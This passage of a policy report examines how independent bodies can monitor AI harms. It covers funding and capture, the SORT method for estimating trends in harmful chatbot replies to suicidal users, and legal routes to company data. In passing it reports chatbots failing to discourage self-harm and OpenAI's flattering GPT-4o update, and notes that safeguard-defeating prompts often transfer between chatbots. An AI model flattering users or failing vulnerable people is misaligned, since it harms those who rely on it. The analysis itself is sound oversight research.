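| Delaying or vetoing publication | The government | The Commission | The board publishes its own rulings | METR, but a company may require approval |
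| Ending the work | The government; companies can end access | EU lawmakers | Meta, if it stops funding the trust | Donors; companies can end access |

The last column shows why a body's independence depends on more than the source of its money. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, and said that none of its other published reports had this condition. Donations had protected METR from financial pressure, but it still had to accept OpenAI's terms to get sensitive information.

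The AI Office is best placed to get data. However, it enforces the rules whose effects it would have to examine, and the Commission also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. The Act also gives the Office little independent evidence to start from. Belli notes that the law depends mainly on companies' own tests and disclosures.

### Political pressure

AISI is independent of AI companies but not of governments, including a foreign one. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had already declined to submit a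 model once in the previous month.

AISI could do little about it because it has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days, when the White House changed its mind. In November a committee of MPs listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents. A British statute would help, but it might not have settled this dispute, since the companies would have had to choose between a British legal demand and an American request.

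AISI's own government can also have mixed motives. The DSIT press release announcing a "reset" of the institute in early 2025 quoted Anthropic's chief executive on how its chatbot, Claude, might improve British public services. A government that buys a chatbot for its benefits offices becomes a deployer, so AISI would be investigating its own employer if it studied the chatbot's effects on claimants.

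### Closeness and capture

A monitor that keeps its distance from companies loses some access and expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which it could not have done without the companies' cooperation. AISI also employs people who know how those companies work. Jade Leung, whom the government named vice-chair in September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Someone with that background knows better what a company records and how to ask for it, which the academics working with Meta had to learn as they went.

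The same person may also have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to work there again. Capture happens when a monitor comes to serve the interests of those it watches, and it can happen even if nobody is dishonest. A researcher who needs new data every year may avoid questions that would annoy the company supplying it.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Undisclosed ties were also common among the papers' reviewers and editors. Research with industry ties was less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features, such as ranking algorithms.

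This correlation doesn't prove that the ties changed what anyone studied, because researchers who were already more interested in individual users may have found it easier to work with companies. But companies can influence what a field studies without changing any researcher's interests, if they give data only to people whose questions they like.

Refusing all ties to industry is not always practical. The academics in the election project could turn down Meta's money because their universities had resources. Wagner points out that researchers in many other countries could not afford to. A levy would be fairer. Companies would have to pay into a public fund, and someone else would decide which monitors received the money. Staff from industry are useful too, as long as they declare their interests and stay out of decisions about a recent employer.

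### Terms that protect each power

For each power, the table lists a suggested contract or statute term to protect it and a sign that the monitor has lost it. Several of the terms address problems in the election studies.

| Power | Term | Sign of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The monitor decides what to study and in what order; the company may comment but not refuse | Work on certain features never starts, or studies likely to please the company come out first |
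| Paying | Funding lasts several years, and the payer cannot cut it because of a finding | The payer reopens the budget after a critical report |
| Appointing and dismissing | Members serve fixed terms, can lose their posts only for listed misconduct and must wait before joining a company they monitored | A member leaves early after a critical finding, or goes straight to the company |
| Controlling the data | The monitor gets raw records, a full list of what the company records and notice of any change to the system during a study | Only company staff can run the analysis, or data turn up that the company had said were unavailable |
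| Delaying or vetoing publication | The company has 30 days to point out personal data or trade secrets, after which the monitor may publish | A finished report stays unpublished after the deadline |
| Ending the work | Nobody can end a study early except on listed grounds, and the monitor keeps the data it already has | Access stops soon after an unwelcome result |

None of these signs proves interference by itself. A member may leave early because of illness, and a report may be late because its analysis was wrong. The monitor should therefore have to publish the reason each time, so that outsiders can judge whether it is plausible.

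A contract can secure most of these terms for a single study, but it can't make a company agree to the next one. Lasting access to data therefore requires a legal right. The company's own researchers also need legal protection, which Wagner wants to cover sharing data and volunteering what they know about how their employer works. At present, a Meta researcher who tells an outsider about a dataset the outsider didn't ask for may be taking a risk, and the company has no reason to reward them for it.

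## Turning a concern into a measurable question

A monitor that is free to choose its questions has to choose them carefully, because it will hear about far more harms than it can study. People will describe many of these harms in broad terms, such as "chatbots are bad for teenagers", which nobody can measure until someone specifies which teenagers, which chatbots and what counts as bad.

### Choosing what to study

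Severity and the number of people exposed are the obvious things to consider first, but they often conflict. Police drawing guns on a student is severe but rare. A slight bias in a recruiting model does less harm to each applicant but may affect millions. Sidhu and colleagues note the argument that even minor incidents should be reported because harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe when added up.

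A monitor can wait longer for better evidence when the harm is reversible. It has more time to study wrongly refused benefits, which an office can pay later, than to study errors that cause deaths.

It also matters who bears the harm, since children and people who don't know that AI was involved are less able to protect themselves. Reporting forms can leave victims out. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template focuses narrowly on users, while the OECD's also covers groups such as children.

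A monitor should also check whether anyone else is already tracking the problem. US regulators have required certain companies to report driverless-car crashes since 2021, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes, so another body adds little by counting them again. Conversations between chatbots and suicidal users are a better subject for monitoring because the possible harm is irreversible, most of the high-profile cases involve teenagers, and outsiders depend largely on what companies decide to publish.

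Measures that are easy to count can miss the concern that prompted them. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. They used it for under 15 minutes a day on average, and less than 2% used it for over three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures don't show what happened during that time. The same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests in which testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert.

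OpenAI objected that a link can take hours to start working, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, replied that it had linked some of the accounts early enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the share of conversations that lead to an alert within an hour, counting only conversations on linked accounts in which a teenager expresses suicidal thoughts.

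### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that someone records

If the count of reported incidents doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of incidents. These explanations call for quite different responses.

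The last factor is easy to underestimate. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on. The record then has to be collected for a database and accepted as relevant. If half of the remaining harms drop out at each of these six stages, only one in 64 ends up in the database. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

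Driverless cars show how crash reports can rise with use even as the crash rate falls. US crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, based on the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of driverless miles, 49% and 68%. Using 68% would cut the mileage to about 137 million and raise the 2025 rate to about 7.5, which is still below the 2024 rate.

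### The SORT method

To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts begin with a monitoring question in four parts: Subject, Opportunity, Risk event and Timeframe, or SORT. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They adapted it from a similar formula that medical researchers use to define clinical questions. The table shows the SORT question for the Kenwood case and for their own main example.

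| Part | What it fixes | School gun alerts | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Gun alerts in the district's schools | US users' conversations with chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them | Staff review the alert and cancel it | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | Police confront a student anyway | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
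| Timeframe | The period | One school year | One calendar year |

Changing one part of a question gives a different question about the same harm. The Kenwood question would test for bias if its subject were students in each racial group instead of alerts. A question can also be too narrow. If it covers only completed suicides by teenagers, a search will turn up many near matches, such as adult cases and attempts, but few exact ones. The timeframe matters too, because a year-over-year comparison would probably miss an episode as short as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days.

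The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement, from an authoritative source such as crash filings.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum, since the true number can't be lower than the number of real cases on record.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

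The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. Abstaining counts as a finding, because a regulator learns from it which data are missing. Without that option, an analyst may mistake missing records for evidence of no harm.

The directions of exposure and the harm rate then give one of four trajectories.

| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: investigate urgently | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, but keep watching |
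| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: may need nothing new |

"Mitigating" is an unfortunate name, because total harm may still be growing. If exposure triples, the harm rate has to fall by more than two-thirds before fewer people are harmed. The labels also don't indicate scale, so a Concentrating harm that affects thousands may deserve attention before an Escalating one that affects ten.

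### Suicidal conversations with chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues found no source that directly counts the conversations in their self-harm question. They found two matches in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries, one on an OpenAI statement about suicidal users and the other on harmful chatbot personas. Their database search procedure requires abstaining when either period has fewer than three matches, so the comparison between the two years deserves little weight.

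The main source, though a partial one, is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With 800 million weekly users, the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports this as 1.2 million conversations, which is a different quantity because one person can have several.

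The estimate has three steps:

1. **Users.** Take 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users as American, then divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million US chatbot users. By December 2025 there were about 243 million.
2. **Relevant conversations.** Assume that 0.15% of these users have one such conversation each week, and add up the weeks. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.
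3. **Undesired responses.** Multiply by the share of bad answers from ChatGPT's default model, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

For 2024, 60% of 4 million is 2.4 million. If use grew steadily through 2025, about 5.3 million of that year's conversations took place by the end of July, 2.4 million in August and September, and 4.3 million from October to December. The undesired responses in those periods come to 3.2 million, 0.5 million and 0.3 million, a total of 4 million for 2025.

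The harm rate fell from 0.60 (2.4 ÷ 4) to 0.33 (4 ÷ 12), while total harm rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence.

To calculate how likely each classification is, the analyst first gives every estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means there is a 95% chance that the true number lies between 2 million and 8 million. The chosen factors were 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws random values for all four estimates many times and classifies each draw.

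With these inputs, the harm rate falls in roughly 82% of draws, rises in 14% and barely changes in the rest. As a precaution, the method classifies only the difference between the first two figures, about 68%, and splits it between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to those figures. The result is 58.6% Mitigating, 9.8% Escalating and 31.6% Unclassifiable.

### Testing the estimate

The main weakness is that Mengesha and colleagues derived harm from exposure by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad answers. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back that share, averaged over the year, and the 0.15% cancels out. If it were twice as high in both years, both totals would double and the harm rate would still fall from 0.60 to 0.33. The evidence that chatbots became safer per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's test results.

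The probabilities have a related problem because the random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although any error in exposure carries over into harm. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the exposure error, counting that error only once raises the probability of Mitigating to roughly 80%. Neither this probability nor the original one accounts for a biased source.

OpenAI's tests are a biased source for this purpose because the company chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often, the totals fall from 2.4 million and 4 million to 240,000 and 400,000.

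Chatbots also fail outside tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 69 real messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in only 56.4% of cases. However, the study drew on unusual conversations, so its failure rate, like those from tests, isn't typical.

The share of bad answers also varies greatly between tests. Anthropic tested its Claude models on single messages, longer conversations and real conversations they took over from older models partway through. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared several versions of GPT-5 on prompts about suicide and self-harm.

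| Test | Models, oldest first | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5 (October) | 23%, 9% |
| OpenAI: self-harm instructions | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5 (October) | 19.5%, 11% |
| Anthropic: single messages with clear risk | Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 2.8%, 1.4% |
| Anthropic: longer conversations | Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 44%, 14% |
| Anthropic: conversations taken over partway | Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 64%, 9% |
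| *Beyond Simulations* | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 12%, 44%, 29% |

Claude Opus 4.1 gave bad answers less than 3% of the time on one test and 64% of the time on another, so an analyst cannot take a single ratio of good to bad answers from ChatGPT and apply it to every other chatbot. Products also differ on the same test. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports "high-intensity" harm rates of 8–12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10–23% for GPT-5.5.

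Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both did worse than GPT-5 in *Beyond Simulations*, which casts doubt on the 8% figure for late 2025. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found GPT-5 more dangerous than GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues, however, assume that GPT-5 cut bad answers by two-thirds when it was released.

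The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. Conversations and responses are in millions, and each pair of numbers is for 2024 and 2025, in that order.

| Change | Relevant conversations | Undesired responses | Harm rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 12 | 2.4, 4.0 | 0.60, 0.33 | Mitigating |
| Only 0.075% of users had such conversations in 2024 | 2, 12 | 1.2, 4.0 | 0.60, 0.33 | Mitigating |
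| The US share of users was 12% in 2025 | 4, 8 | 2.4, 2.7 | 0.60, 0.33 | Mitigating |
| Other chatbots, with 40% of use, stayed at 60% bad answers | 4, 12 | 2.4, 5.3 | 0.60, 0.44 | Mitigating |
| From October 2025, 29% of answers were bad | 4, 12 | 2.4, 4.9 | 0.60, 0.41 | Mitigating |
| In 2024, 30% of answers were bad | 4, 12 | 1.2, 4.0 | 0.30, 0.33 | Escalating |

Several of these changes are realistic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base, so the American share may well have fallen. The 29% comes from clinicians, who found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.

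Only the last change reverses the result, and it is hard to rule out. OpenAI published no comparable figure for the models before GPT-4o, and it updated GPT-4o every few months, so a constant 60% from January 2024 to July 2025 is a strong assumption. The harm rate probably fell, since most of the tests show improvement, but the 4 million figure is too uncertain to quote as the number of Americans' conversations that went badly in 2025.

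A better estimate would measure harm separately. The survey in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked 202 people, about half of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, whether a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Researchers could track harm without relying on OpenAI's tests by asking a random sample of users similar questions every year, but they would need other evidence to prove that a chatbot caused an injury.

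Updating the existing estimate would be difficult. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI gave no new figure for how many users have these conversations, and its 2025 figure needs correcting for errors made by the detection software.

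### Why scams and cyberattacks were unclassifiable

People who commit fraud or break into computers don't report their attempts, and their intended victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

The question about scams was how many Americans exposed to investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voices lose money each year. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from 48,000 in 2024. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, a count the FBI had not published before. About 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The estimate of harm therefore varies by a factor of 14 depending on which complaints are counted. It also leaves out victims who never complain, and older surveys suggest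 that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a Better Business Bureau.

Exposure is even harder to estimate, because nobody counts the attempts. About 249 million American adults use the internet, but that number hardly changes, so using it as the denominator would make the harm rate rise whenever complaints did. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would classify the trend as Mitigating, but they lacked good enough figures to support this.

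The data on cyberattacks came from Verizon, a telecoms company that collects reports of security incidents from investigators, insurers and police. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the fall may only reflect how incidents were recorded. At large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. Verizon doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

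A yearly survey of a random sample of adults could supply both numbers for scams by asking whether they had seen one, whether it seemed to use AI and whether they had lost money. People can't always recognise a deepfake, so social media companies would also need to disclose how many users saw each scam advert before it was removed. For cyberattacks, financial firms would have to report both failed attacks and breaches, including the size of each and any evidence that it involved AI. Large financial firms must disclose certain incidents to government authorities, so the authorities may already hold some of this data and could publish yearly totals without naming any firm.

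## Getting access to the evidence

Monitors can get data on an AI system's effects in seven main ways, listed here roughly from most to least dependent on the company: the company's published figures, access by agreement, regulators' legal powers, researchers' legal rights, data donation, test accounts, and public posts and court records.

### Published figures

A company's own figures can cover every user, unlike an outside sample. For example, only OpenAI could have produced its estimate of how many users have suicidal conversations. But the company decides what to count, how to define it and whether to keep publishing the figures. Pratt and Tanjaya found that most providers share little. Anthropic is an early exception. It publishes reports on how people use Claude, based partly on Clio, a tool that sorts conversations by topic.

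The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the page. This makes it easier to notice when a company changes its account from one year to the next, but companies still write their own risk assessments.

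### Access by agreement

Agreements with companies can give outsiders evidence they could not get alone, as one with Meta did for the 2020 election studies. Stein and colleagues suggest that AI companies could regularly share aggregated data on use, as payment companies already do with the UK's Office for National Statistics. They warn that companies on good terms with a government may supply most of its information. A monitor could then know very little about any but the most careful companies.

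The company can also withdraw access it has already given. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, a few months before a US presidential election. It opened the replacement, the Meta Content Library, only to academics and non-profit researchers, so most newsrooms lost access. Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture of its platforms, which was fair, since the tool did not show how many people had viewed a post. It also said that the new tool offered better data and would help it meet new legal requirements.

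According to Belli, after Twitter ended free access for academics, it charged up to tens of thousands of dollars a month, more than many researchers could pay. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, points out that access matters more now that governments and courts are imposing safety measures. For example, if Meta limits teenagers' screen time as part of a settlement, someone outside the company should check whether the limits work.

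### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers to obtain evidence about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, plus any other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its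 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are strong but designed for inspecting models. An evaluator who sends a model 5,000 prompts learns how it answers them, but not what real users ask. The Act doesn't specify whether "other information" could include a sample of users' conversations, and a provider would probably resist handing one over. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public may see little of what it finds. An independent monitor cannot use the powers and can only try to persuade the Commission or the scientific panel that there is something to investigate. The Commission may have other priorities.

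The DSA gives the Commission separate powers over the services it designates as very large. The Commission can request information, inspect premises and order access to databases and algorithms. Because these powers cover the service people use, they may be more useful for studying conversations.

### Researchers' rights under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers obtain a company's data even if the company doesn't want to share it. The article applies only to services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

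Under Article 40(12), researchers from universities and non-profits apply directly to the company for data that is already public. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) record that the Commission reached preliminary findings against X in July 2024, and against TikTok and Meta in October 2025, for giving researchers inadequate access to this data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this.

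Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public, and the procedure is much more demanding:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, lists what the application has to show. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, be able to keep the data secure, need the particular data and period requested, study a systemic risk or the measures against it, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
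2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most of the designated services, this is Ireland. A researcher in another country can apply to the regulator there, but that regulator only gives an opinion.
3. Within 80 working days, the deciding regulator either sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
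4. The company can ask for changes, for example because it doesn't have the data. Commercial sensitivity is not an automatic ground for refusal, though it may justify stricter security. The company can also ask for mediation, but the regulator keeps the final say.
5. The researcher receives the data or works on it in a secure environment. The regulator can withdraw access at any time, according to the Irish law firm Matheson.

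Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first requests in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, they applied for posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to supply and for non-public material such as content that users had reported. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven grounds.

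One of these was that they hadn't proved they were eligible researchers, although they worked full time at universities. They had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. They also hadn't justified the data they wanted or proved that they could keep it secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. That is sensible advice, but two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and still couldn't get through it, so a small charity has little chance.

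By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

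Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. This seems to be a mistake, since AlgorithmWatch itself says only that it has requested figures on how many people still visit websites after a search.

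Nobody yet knows how good the data will be. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of what they hold, which would have helped the academics who had to guess what Meta recorded. Weller found the catalogues superficial. Researchers can ask for data that isn't listed, but it is hard to ask for a dataset without knowing that it exists. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies can also exploit the DSA's failure to define "data" by taking it to mean ready-made, anonymised statistics. Statistics might be of little use for studying chatbots without the conversations behind them.

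On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot covered by these rules, DW reported. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The list of designated services had not changed again by 18 October (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so no other chatbot was on it in its own right.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission relied on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could arguably be treated as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. If that argument fails, researchers may be able to get records of searches but not of the long, personal conversations that cause the most concern. Article 40 also doesn't apply to smaller apps, so one with five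 million lonely users would be exempt however dangerous it was.

### Data donation

In data donation, users give researchers a copy of their own records. They can export their chat history, install a browser extension that records what they see, or use a chatbot that the researchers provide. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, used the last method. It gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and share what they typed.

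Donated records show real conversations in full, and researchers can ask donors what happened afterwards. But volunteers are not typical users. Someone ashamed of a conversation may delete it before donating the rest, and someone a chatbot has seriously harmed may be in no state to volunteer. The number of harmful conversations in a donated collection is therefore a poor measure of how common they are overall.

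Companies can obstruct donation too. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed an extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. In August 2021, Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official advertising data. It said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not agreed to take part. It also cited its obligations under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

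The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook itself displayed on the adverts. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook's legal excuse was therefore poor, but the general worry about bystanders is still reasonable, and it is stronger for chat logs than for adverts.

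Export tools are harder to remove in Europe, where data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Elsewhere, a company may be free to remove them.

### Test accounts and safe harbours

A monitor can also open accounts and pose as users. This tests the finished product, including filters and parental controls that an evaluation of the model alone would miss. The monitor knows exactly what it asked, so it can repeat the test after an update or on a rival product. But these tests don't show how often real people ask the same thing.

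Testers may have to break a company's terms of service, which often forbid giving a false age or trying to get round safeguards, and they may lose their accounts or receive legal threats for doing so. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend good-faith researchers' accounts for their research, and not to sue them if they follow set rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting serious flaws before publishing them. To stop companies favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, or companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

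Approval in advance would largely keep out criminals who claim to be researchers, and a company could still act against anyone who broke the rules. It would be harder to agree on what counts as good faith when a study embarrasses the company, so the company shouldn't be the only judge.

A second paper by Longpre and co-authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, a channel at each company for reports of all kinds of flaws, and a centre that passes reports to every company affected. The centre is needed because a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. Software companies have long done something similar with security bugs.

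AI companies have only partly adopted legal protections for outside researchers. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and offered some legal protection for security research. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety, but Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Pratt and Tanjaya found that providers of closed models had consistent procedures for reporting software security problems, but still recommended that companies explore legal safe harbours. A tester who finds a way to steal passwords therefore has a clearer way to report it than one who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice to children.

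### Public posts and court records

Public posts are often the first evidence of a new problem, as they were when users mocked the flattering GPT-4o update. Collecting them requires little help from the AI company, although the social network that hosts them can restrict access, as X did. People mostly post what is funny or shocking, and they can leave out the prompts that led to an answer.

Court records can reveal more, because a judge can order a company to produce internal documents and punish it for refusing. The figures on Instagram's recommendations of adult groomers became public this way. However, lawyers choose documents to win a case about particular people, courts keep many of those documents secret, and a settlement can prevent any more from being released.

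Litigation can also give outsiders access to large numbers of conversations. In November 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to The New York Times and other publishers that were suing it over copyright. The users had not chosen to take part, and OpenAI objected that the order would invade their privacy.

### Privacy in chat logs

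Privacy is a real constraint on this work, although companies sometimes use it as an excuse. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. They also describe other people. A teenager who asks how to help a sister with bulimia has disclosed the sister's illness without her consent. Deleting names isn't enough, because a school, a rare illness and a parent's job may together identify one family.

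A secure room, which EU law calls a secure processing environment, lets approved researchers work with the records without taking copies away. Staff should check that results identify nobody before they leave the room. A secure room is the best safeguard for work that requires reading conversations, though strangers still read them. EU rules allow the company or a third party to run the room. A third party is better, because a company that runs it could see which problems the researchers were looking for.

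With aggregate queries, the monitor sends a question to whoever holds the data and gets back only a count, so nobody outside has to read the conversations. But software must decide which conversations match, and the monitor can't see its mistakes. If the software misses slang for laxatives, for example, the count will be too low but still look plausible.

Minimum group sizes protect people in small categories by suppressing any count below, say, ten. This can hide rare harms completely. If each of the EU's 27 countries had eight harmful conversations, a table by country would be blank despite a total of 216. The rule can also fail to protect people. Suppose 41 teenagers asked about vomiting after meals, and the same query without one small town returns 40. Both numbers are large enough to release, but subtracting them reveals that one teenager in that town asked. The data holder can prevent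 this by refusing overlapping queries or adding small random errors to each count. An error of three changes a count of 12 by a quarter but hardly affects a count of 40,000.

Asking users for consent respects their choices best and allows follow-up interviews, but it produces the unrepresentative samples described above. A user also can't consent on behalf of the sister. A child may need a parent's permission, and many children won't donate conversations that a parent might then see.

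The most sensible way to measure harm is usually to use aggregate queries for the totals and check a random sample by hand in a secure room. Asking people for consent is best reserved for finding out what happened to them after the conversation.

### An example: dieting advice to minors

Suppose a monitor wants to know how often a chatbot gives minors harmful dieting advice. Its monitoring question might be, "Of the conversations each year in which users aged 13 to 17 ask about losing weight, how many contain advice that a panel of dietitians would call dangerous?"

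| Route | What it could answer | What it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | How many teenagers use the chatbot, and perhaps how many ask about dieting | Whether the dietitians would object to the answers |
| Agreement | How many answers in a supplied sample are dangerous | Whether the company left out the worst conversations |
| Commission's AI Act powers | How the model answers set prompts, and what the provider's own tests found | What teenagers really ask, unless the Commission also gets conversations |
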